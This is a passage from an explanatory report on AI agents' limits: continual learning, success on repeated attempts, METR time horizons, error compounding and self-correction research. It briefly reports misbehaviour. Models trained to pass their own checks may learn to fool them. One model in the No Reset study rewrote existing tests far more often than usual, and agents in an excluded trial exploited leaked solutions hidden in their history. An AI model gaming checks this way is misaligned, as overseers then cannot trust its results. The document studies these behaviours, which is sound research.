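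Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended a similar view in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He described learning within the context as like human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-lived. He thought that this and ordinary training might be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for very large numbers of AI systems with the abilities of top experts. He was sure that they were enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue. He gave the example of programming, where a new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. He said that Claude Code's lack of a year's experience at the company was not one of customers' main complaints about it.

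Amodei sells these models, but his example is a good one. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code itself contains what a newcomer has to know. Amodei took this as confirmation that reading can replace the six months where the knowledge exists in writing. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of a job anybody has written down. For the job of Patel's video editor, Amodei imagined an agent that watches the old interviews, reads what people say about them online, studies the history of edits and asks the staff questions. The history would show the cuts but seldom the reasons for them, which may exist only in the memory of whoever made them.

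Six months is also a lot to fit in a model's context. A person reading 250 words a minute would get through a context of a million tokens in 37 hours, or about one working week. Patel estimates that a single hour of video takes up around a million tokens, so the footage of a three-hour interview would overflow that context before the agent started editing. An agent can look things up as it needs them, but it has to know what to look for.

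Storage is a further limit. As a model reads, it keeps intermediate results for every token in the context, a store that engineers call the KV cache. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Patel gives a figure of 320 kilobytes per token, or about 2.6 million bits. He compares this with what training leaves behind. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have room for

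(70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits) / (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

The context therefore stores about 35 million times as much data per token as the weights do. This may help explain why a model can pick up a correction from one sentence in its context but needs huge numbers of examples in training. It also means that long contexts take a lot of memory. Patel suggested to Amodei that six months of work might take 10 million or 100 million tokens. At Llama's rate, 100 million tokens would fill 32 terabytes for a single user, though newer designs need less memory. Amodei called this an engineering problem and said nothing prevents longer contexts from working.

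Patel asked Amodei why models get worse as their contexts fill up. Amodei replied that this can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones. In his June essay, Patel took this as a hint that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, such as building a business from scratch. He admitted that he might be reading too much into the remark. He probably was, because Amodei was describing a fault that developers can fix by training on longer contexts, though Amodei acknowledged that this may be harder.

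The essay gives better reasons for wanting models to store lessons in their weights. People compress their experiences instead of keeping a full record, and Patel thinks this compression is part of how they understand things. He points to the rare people who can recall tables of random numbers years later but struggle with metaphors and abstractions. He also thinks it wasteful that a company uses 30% to 50% of its computing to run models for customers and the models learn nothing from it. He compares the models to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom exercises but is never allowed an internship.

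But Patel also found a difficulty that his earlier essays had not spelled out, which is that a model loses the ability to learn from a single example once a lesson moves from the context to the weights. Cursor's code-completion model does learn from use, but it learns the same thing from all its users, over more than 400 million requests a day. A human could learn plenty from one person's session, but it contains far too little data for this kind of training. By 2026, Patel had therefore come to treat learning on the job and sample efficiency as closely connected problems.

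### Whether learning is what holds agents back

Sample efficiency was already central to Greenblatt's reply a year earlier. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does to a model. People get this feedback from colleagues or by judging the results themselves. Models are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for passing their own checks, which they may learn to fool. They also learn less from each attempt. Patel had written that this kind of training is "just not a deliberate, adaptive process" like human learning, but Greenblatt sees only a difference of degree, and models were improving on both weaknesses.

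Greenblatt does not expect the difference to vanish soon, however. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected AI companies to soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth, for a single training run. If a model could learn as efficiently as the best humans, with no more computing than a brain, such a run would make it vastly more capable than any person. Greenblatt thinks companies are more likely to make up for poor sample efficiency with more data, practice environments and computing. In that case, he expects AI to automate AI research before it can match the best humans at learning on the job.

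Greenblatt's other objection was that on most useful tasks, agents fail for other reasons before poor learning becomes a problem. In mid-2025, agents working alone on software could not match a person who had three hours. He attributed this to their being bad at acting as agents or simply confused, which more experience at the company would not have fixed. Events since then mostly support him. Agents have improved enormously on the Remote Labor Index without carrying anything over from one project to the next. Fable 5.1 made an unreadable graphic for Epoch despite having plenty of examples to follow, so missing information was hardly the problem there either. But Greenblatt was describing what held agents back at the time. As developers fix these other weaknesses, poor learning is more likely to be the remaining obstacle.

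Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has partly changed his mind about whether AI systems can learn on the job. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that people should think of an agent as an employee or an intern, and that companies didn't hire agents for such work because the agents "just don't work". He said they lacked intelligence, couldn't handle enough kinds of input and couldn't operate a computer well. He added that "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He guessed that fixing all this would take about a decade, based on his intuition from some fifteen years in the field.

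Four months later Karpathy wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited better models that stay coherent and persist through long tasks. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work* links the change to the release of Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2. So in programming, at least, agents became useful without being able to remember what somebody told them last week, as Greenblatt and Amodei would have predicted. Karpathy still wanted a person to supply direction, judgement and taste, which are much of what Patel values in an editor who has been with him for years. According to Transformer, Karpathy also expected continual learning to require a major change in the algorithms, and put the field "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution.

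### The case for a deeper gap

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks models lack something more basic. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said they generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. He described asking a model to fix a bug. It apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it apologises again and brings back the first.

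Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, though he thinks models are an even more extreme case. He and Patel both expected a student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well to have the better career. If the comparison holds, more practice environments would make a model better at what it practises but leave it weak in a new office.

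Sutskever accepts that evolution also trained humans for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and robustly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people may simply have better learning methods. He thinks this is partly because they have an inner sense of how well they are doing, which researchers call a value function. A teenager learning to drive can tell straight away that she is driving badly, and after ten hours she can drive. A model in ordinary reinforcement learning gets its score only at the end of the task.

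This is close to what Greenblatt calls self-checking, but Sutskever does not think it is the main issue. He says a value function would only let a model learn faster what it could have learned anyway. He believes that poor generalisation points to some principle of learning that researchers have yet to apply, and that humans prove better generalisation is possible. He has ideas about what the principle is but declined to discuss them, so outsiders have little to assess.

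Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, he complains that a large language model learns nothing once people are using it, since its "weights never change". His deeper reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains so many other minds. Whatever a mind knows is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Training on artificial data can't replace this adjustment, since any simulation is tiny compared with the real world.

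The hypothesis is a good argument against trying to teach a model every job in advance, but it doesn't show that the model has to adjust by changing its weights. An agent that reads a note about consignment goods has also adjusted to its part of the world, and Javed agrees that the context can hold some of what a model needs. He insists on changing the weights because of cases where something more basic changes. For example, some people lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are, and at first they can't walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, and it is hard to imagine them learning this from a note.

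Javed says the obstacle is the algorithm, because updating a whole model on one example leads to catastrophic forgetting. Cursor avoids this by using large batches, but he would rather teach his own copy something specific than "fight with 100,000 other people" over a shared one. Sutton calls the forgetting "totally curable" with methods they have been developing, though Javed doubts that anyone could add these to an existing model, so developers would have to train a new one from scratch. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to do this, and Sutton mentions that he had talked that day with his interviewers, who are venture capitalists, about investing. Their account of the problem agrees with Patel's, but their solution is still only planned.

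### From missing learning to missing jobs

Patel's reasons have changed more than his conclusion. In June 2025 he saw no obvious route to continual learning, so he bet on 2032. By December he expected it to arrive in stages, as in-context learning had after GPT-3. He thought a lab would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. In June 2026 he saw several promising methods and no longer thought model design was the main obstacle.

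Patel also sketched how learning might work at the end of 2027. An agent works beside somebody for a week and gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer trains the underlying model on what the agent learned that week, perhaps with extra practice in simulations. Patel gave no odds for this, and it needn't conflict with his bet on 2032, since the first version could be much worse than a human. According to Transformer, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas had made the bolder prediction that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. In August 2026, Patel still described it as something to come, and still held that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people while it depends on notes. Amodei gave about even odds that an AI would match an editor with six months' experience one to three years from February 2026.

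Even if Patel is right about the learning, his conclusion about jobs needs more support. He infers that something is missing from the models partly because firms have been slow to use them. Amodei attributes some of the delay to the fact that a company's leaders have to justify the expense, persuade the managers below them and then introduce the tool to perhaps 3,000 developers. Patel dismisses this kind of explanation as "cope". He says firms hire skilled immigrants all the time, and a model that was really like a person would be easier to bring in because it could read all the company's messages in minutes. His reply is fair for a model that could fully replace a person, but it is weaker for a tool that does half of somebody's work, because the firm then has to decide who does the other half.

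Patel also does not think that better learning would be enough. He expects that by 2030 the labs will have made significant progress on it and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that humans will still do much knowledge work because something else will turn out to be missing. Mowshowitz doubts that better learning is even necessary. Transformer quotes him as saying that models stuck at about their current level, without continual learning, could still have a "transformational impact". Their views may be closer than they sound, since a loss of just under a quarter of white-collar employment would be an enormous change.

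A firm can also cut jobs without giving any whole job to an agent. Suppose a firm with ten bookkeepers lets agents enter the invoices. It might keep three people, who know the suppliers, remember which goods are on consignment and correct the agents' entries. The other seven would lose their jobs even though the agents never got better at the work.

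## Reliability over repeated attempts and long tasks

The number of bookkeepers that firm has to keep depends on how much of the agents' work somebody has to check. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that enters an invoice correctly today may get the same invoice wrong tomorrow. Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same or similar work. An average score, such as the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, doesn't measure that consistency.

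### Succeeding every time

To measure reliability, researchers run an agent on each task several times and calculate pass^k, the share of tasks it solves in all k attempts. The similar-looking pass@k is the share it solves in at least one attempt.

Suppose two agents enter ten kinds of invoice, five times each, and both get 80% of the entries right. One agent always gets eight kinds right and always gets the other two wrong, so its pass^5 is 80%. The firm can give those two kinds to a person and let the agent do the rest unchecked. The other agent has an 80% chance of getting any given entry right, so its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and somebody has to check everything it does. Yet it would look like the better agent by pass@5, where it would score almost 100% and the first agent 80%.

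Real agents fall between these extremes. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 95 tasks on a simulated smartphone that had email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The agent attempted each task five times from a fresh start and succeeded in 70.9% of attempts. It solved 45 tasks every time (a pass^5 of 47.4%), 40 sometimes and 10 never. By these counts, about a third of its successes came on tasks that it failed at least once. An employer who sees the agent succeed once at a task therefore can't assume that it will succeed every time.

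### How errors add up

A long task offers many chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent repairs a mistake with probability r. Each step then leaves a lasting error with probability e(1 − r). If the steps are independent, the agent gets the whole task right with probability

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

On a 100-step task with a 2% chance of error at each step, an agent that repairs none of its mistakes succeeds 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). Repairing half of them raises this to 37%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 82% (0.998¹⁰⁰). In this formula, repairing nine in ten mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many, but an agent that can't tell when its work is wrong repairs almost none. To get 99% of such tasks right, an agent could leave only about one unrepaired error per 10,000 steps.

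The steps of real work are rarely independent, because one cause can produce many mistakes. An agent that doesn't know the rule about consignment goods gets every consignment invoice wrong and may get all the others right. When errors cluster, more jobs are completed without error than the formula predicts from the average error rate, and the remaining jobs contain more errors. For example, if half of all jobs have an error rate of 0.4% per step and the other half 3.6%, the average is still 2%, but the agent completes 35% of 100-step jobs without error instead of the predicted 13%.

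Independence can also fail in ways that lower the agent's chance of success. If it calculates a tax bill from a wrong total, the tax bill will be wrong too. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work depends on it and the harder it is to repair, so r is not constant across the task.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how success falls as tasks get longer. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

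ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length, measured by how long a human takes to do it, and α and β are numbers that METR fits for each agent. Each doubling of t lowers the odds of success by the same factor. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which p is 80%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% figure is more useful to an employer who wants to hand over work without reviewing it, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out. However, an agent that fails one time in five still needs a lot of review.

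Horizons have grown quickly since then. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached about 4.9 hours at 50% in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours some ten weeks later. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still about what it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be around seven hours.

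The exact time horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR's tests then had few very long tasks and the model passed most of them. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and has since added much longer tasks. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in these estimates could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time by less than 10%.

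Proportionally equal increases in the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

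METR warns that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish much faster. It also cautions that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a professional's normal day of work. METR's human testers had never seen the project before, so they were more like new hires or freelancers, and an employee who knows the project would often need less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse when the work is messier or when people judge it as a whole.

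The November update shows how much this can matter. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers judge the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

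Naam (2026) estimated the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He found that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure those extrapolated horizons, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But even if the gap were much smaller, an employer shouldn't assume that a model's time horizon applies to office work.

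### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

METR's curve describes how success falls with length without explaining why. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in human time. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

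S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

This is the same compounding formula, applied to minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. At the time, the best model METR had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data.

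If the constant failure rate model were right, it would suggest that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part ruins the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord noticed that the people in METR's tests did not follow this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. One explanation is that people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

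But Ord also noted that the human curve could look like this even if nobody ever corrected a mistake. METR combined people of different ability, and the best of them may have completed most of the long tasks that got done. The same problem arises when some tasks are harder per minute than others. In the earlier example with easy and hard jobs, success falls from 35% at 100 steps to 22% at 200, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 12% (35% squared). The average failure rate seems to decline even though the rate for each kind of job is constant.

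Newer data don't fit the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis after a reanalysis of METR's results with a slightly more general formula:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the difficult start is more likely to finish. k was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to workers with the same 50% horizon.

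| Length of the task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, but people with the same horizon would do better still. k had hardly changed as models improved. Newer models failed less at every stage of a task, but their failure rate didn't fall more steeply as the task went on. This could be because developers had reduced agents' mistakes without making them much better at recovering from them, but the mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce some of this pattern. Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. Its long 50% horizon and mediocre 80% horizon should mean a low, human-like k, but its estimated k was similar to other models'.

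Employers often need much more than 80% reliability, and the formulas disagree widely at those levels. For GPT-5, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while METR's curve implies about half a minute. Ord reports that his revised formula gives 99% horizons a twentieth as long as METR's curve does and fits the existing data about equally well. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are nearly the same. Their similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. METR (2026) acknowledges that doing better on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

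### Whether consistency has risen as fast as accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested consistency by running 15 models five times on every task. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

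They found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months in which accuracy rose a lot. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Their overall score combines consistency with how well the agent copes with changed conditions and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when somebody reworded the instructions. The agents' stated confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA they did not get better at telling which of their answers were wrong. A manager would need them to do this in order to check only the doubtful answers.

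The consistency score can fall when a model improves. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. They chose this formula to separate consistency from accuracy. But if an older model always failed a task and a better model solves it in three runs out of five, the score for that task drops from 1 to 0.04. An employer would be unlikely to consider that a decline, and pass^5 would not fall. The flat trend may therefore be partly due to tasks that models used to fail every time and now sometimes complete.

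This helps reconcile the Princeton results with METR's. In METR's original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212, so agents were becoming more dependable on tasks of any given length. At the current pace, a task at GPT-5's 50% horizon would fall within a later model's 80% horizon after about nine months. Meanwhile, agents begin to complete longer tasks, but unreliably. An employer who keeps giving agents the hardest work they can manage will keep seeing inconsistent results, but should see fewer by waiting a year before handing over a task.

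The Princeton study covers only two tests and one harness for each, and Rabanser and colleagues say other harnesses could give different results. They also switched off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They argue that how reliable an employer needs an agent to be depends on whether anyone reviews its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it for unsupervised work.

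### Task after task without a reset

All of these tests give the agent a fresh start on every task, whereas an employee begins each task with the files, habits and assumptions left over from the last one. Froger and colleagues, most of them at Meta, arranged the smartphone tasks in sequences of up to 20, and 420 programming tasks from a test called SWE-Bench Pro in sequences of up to 40. An agent worked through each sequence in a single session, keeping its conversation and files. Because the tasks and grading stayed the same, they could compare each result with the same agent's result from a fresh start.

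On average, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did almost as well as before, while the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points. Consistency fell more, with the share of tasks that an agent solved in every attempt dropping in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. On the 95 smartphone tasks described earlier, GPT-5.4's average fell from 70.9% to 68.2%, but its pass^5 fell from 47.4% to 33.7%. On the programming tasks, its average hardly changed, but the share it solved in all three attempts fell from 44.5% to 36.9%. The agents could still solve nearly all the same tasks at least once. Consistency probably fell because each attempt now began from a different history, and some histories were more helpful than others.

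Part of the history was small programs that the agents on the smartphone wrote to look things up and reused in later tasks. One program fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so it would miss any contacts beyond that. Agents whose programs stopped at a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for agents whose programs checked that they had everything. Froger and colleagues did not assign the programs at random, so the limits may not explain the whole difference.

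The agents also put in less effort, producing 20% to 60% fewer output tokens per task. On the smartphone, the drop began with the second task, long before the context was full. On the programming tasks, they looked at fewer files before making changes. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could do without the extra reading because they already knew the code, as an experienced employee would. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut back more, made broad, careless edits, and rewrote existing tests about ten times as often as it did from a fresh start.

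When Froger and colleagues let the agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of history on the programming tasks, all three models did worse. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower than it did with a fresh start. Very small contexts also caused trouble, because the harness had to keep replacing the history with summaries that left out information.

Training helped more, as Froger and colleagues found when they trained a smaller Meta model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on series of smartphone tasks that each began with a long history already in the model's context. On the programming tasks, which were not part of this training, the loss from working without a reset shrank from 20.2 points to 6.0. Training on the same smartphone tasks one at a time left the loss at 21.9 points. Training on single tasks that followed a long history cut it to 6.3 points, so most of the benefit came from practising with a long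 history. The model trained on whole series also kept testing its own code late in a series, when the others had almost stopped.

In an early trial that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a setup error left the correct solutions in the code's hidden history. Agents working without a reset found them during the first tasks and kept looking there, and by the third task they were solving everything. Agents that were reset between tasks never exploited the error, because each reset erased what they had discovered.

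## How agents notice and repair their own mistakes

An agent that makes mistakes can still deliver good work if it recovers, meaning that it notices and repairs them before it delivers the result. Recovery is most useful when nobody points the mistake out, because a manager who has to find every error saves little time by delegating.

### Four steps in the invoice example

Suppose the invoice agent now has the rule about consignment goods, but overlooks the word "consignment" in the small print of one of sixty invoices. It books twelve crates under the invoice date, 9 April, although they arrived on 28 March. Later the agent has access to the warehouse's stock count from 31 March.

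To recover, the agent first has to detect that something is wrong. The ledger balances with either date, and the accounting software accepts both. Only the stock count reveals the mistake, because it includes twelve crates that are missing from the March ledger. The agent won't notice the mistake if it never compares the count with the ledger, or if it attributes the difference to a miscount.

Next the agent has to find the cause of the difference, which could be a wrong date, a lost invoice or a counting error. If it wrongly concludes that an invoice was lost, it will enter the crates a second time, and the firm will seem to owe for them twice.

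Even if the agent has found the right cause, its repair can do new damage. The agent may add an entry in March and forget to delete the one in April, or it may change the date on all of this supplier's invoices, including those for ordinary purchases.

Finally, the agent has to check the repair. Rereading the new entry only confirms that the agent typed what it meant to type, so it needs to compare the whole ledger with the stock count again and make sure the April figures are still right.

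An agent that gets each of the first three steps right nine times in ten repairs about 73% of its mistakes. If it also catches nine in ten of its failed repairs and tries those once more, it repairs about 85%. Further attempts cannot raise this above 90%, because the agent never noticed the other tenth of its mistakes, so much of the research has been about detection.

### Asking a model to look again

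Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied the simplest kind of detection, in which a model answers a question and then reviews its answer using only its own abilities. The models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning this way, and sometimes their scores fell after the review. They lacked an outside signal, such as a failed test for a programmer or the stock count for the invoice agent.

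Reviewing its own answers can lower a model's score even if the model has some ability to spot errors. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If it then fixes 6 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, its score drops to 78, even though it was three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. An agent whose first attempts are better has to be more selective about what it changes, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

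Reasoning models, which became common after that study, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, so the training also rewards rechecking a doubtful step when that leads to the right result. Much of the reviewing now happens before the user sees anything.

This training may have strengthened an ability that models already had. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the written reasoning of several openly available models and let them continue. The models often recovered, either by acknowledging and correcting the error or by continuing with the right value without mentioning it. Even models without special training in long reasoning recovered from errors.

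Even so, models without reasoning training are often worse at correcting their own errors than errors from elsewhere. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests this by placing the same error either in outside text or in the model's own output. It calls the difference in how well a model corrects the two its "blind spot", which averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without reasoning training. This is consistent with Silver and colleagues, since a model can fix many of its own errors and still fix more of somebody else's.

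The blind spot shrank by 89.3% when the model's output had to continue with a correction marker such as "Wait". So the models could usually have fixed the error but didn't start checking for it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why the blind spot arises and when such a marker closes it. It also cites evidence that the information a model has about its own reliability limits how well it can correct itself.

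Every marked passage in the test contained an error, whereas most of an agent's work on invoices is correct. A harness could easily insert "Wait" after every step, but the agent would then have to review 59 good entries to catch one bad one, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this would introduce errors into some of the good ones. Comparing the ledger with the stock count takes less work and identifies the entry that needs attention.

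### When mistakes stay in the context

A mistake the agent misses stays in its context and can make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of common five-letter words paired with numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

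Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small and medium-sized models in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models also became less accurate at individual additions as the series went on, whereas people usually get better at a task with practice.

Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could have caused this drop in accuracy. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. When the history had no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect, so length alone didn't explain the drop in these models. They did worse as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

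They attribute the problem to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a column of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model follow good examples in its context. Larger models are better at continuing a text, which may be why increasing model size did not fix the problem.

Reasoning did remove the effect, at least in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning switched on, their accuracy on the hundredth turn stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues think reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success at the task instead of a likely continuation. They also found that the models never referred to the earlier answers in their reasoning. For models without reasoning, deleting the history reduced the effect, but instructing them to verify each answer did not fully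 remove it.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its existing total, even if that total was wrong. A model can therefore score perfectly on this measure without ever correcting the total. An accounts agent that never looked back at its earlier answers would enter today's invoices correctly but leave in place a balance that had been wrong since March.

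Models can also complete many steps without leaving an error unrepaired. Sinha and colleagues tested how many numbers several models could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors are independent, GPT-5 left about one unrepaired error per 10,000 additions. But few steps in office work are this simple, and Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tests, including GAIA.

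A follow-up with the same small Qwen3 models, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), replaced the running total with a counter, which the model wrote down at each step and read back at the next. The count stayed accurate where the total had not, partly because adding one is easier than looking up a two-digit number and adding that. But when the researchers inserted blocks of other text into the context, accuracy fell far more for the count than for the work on each item. An agent with this weakness could enter each invoice correctly but lose track of which ones it had entered.

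The strongest current models may cope better than these small ones. When Froger and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 without a reset, a long history hardly lowered the models' average scores. The models did become less consistent, and past errors may be one reason.

### Taking over a failed attempt

Recovery is harder when the mistakes have also changed the files. Letta, which makes software for agents with memory, tested this kind of recovery in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). It had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent operates a computer by typing commands. Five stronger models then took over the failed attempts from the state in which GPT-4o mini had left the computer.

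The five models had averaged 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start. On the inherited attempts they averaged 11.2%, a fall of 57%.

Some of this drop probably comes from the choice of tasks. Letta kept only those that GPT-4o mini had failed, which removed the easiest ones. If GPT-4o mini had solved one task in ten, for instance, and the stronger models could solve all of those, leaving them out would by itself lower the average from 26.3% to about 18%.

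A second comparison avoids this problem. Letta gave the models the altered computer either alone, with a summary of the earlier actions, or with the full list of them. The summary lowered the scores and the full list lowered them further, even though a person who takes over a colleague's unfinished work normally wants to know what the colleague tried. An employer whose agent is stuck might therefore do better to restore the original files and start a new session than to let it continue.

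The order of the models also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start, with 34.8%, but came third at recovery, where GPT-5 came first despite scoring 20.2% from a clean start. The NeurIPS version of *Recovery-Bench* treats this as evidence that recovery is a separate ability, but with only five models and scores this low, the exact ranking is weak evidence. The inherited mistakes also came from a much weaker model, and a strong agent's own mistakes are probably harder to spot.

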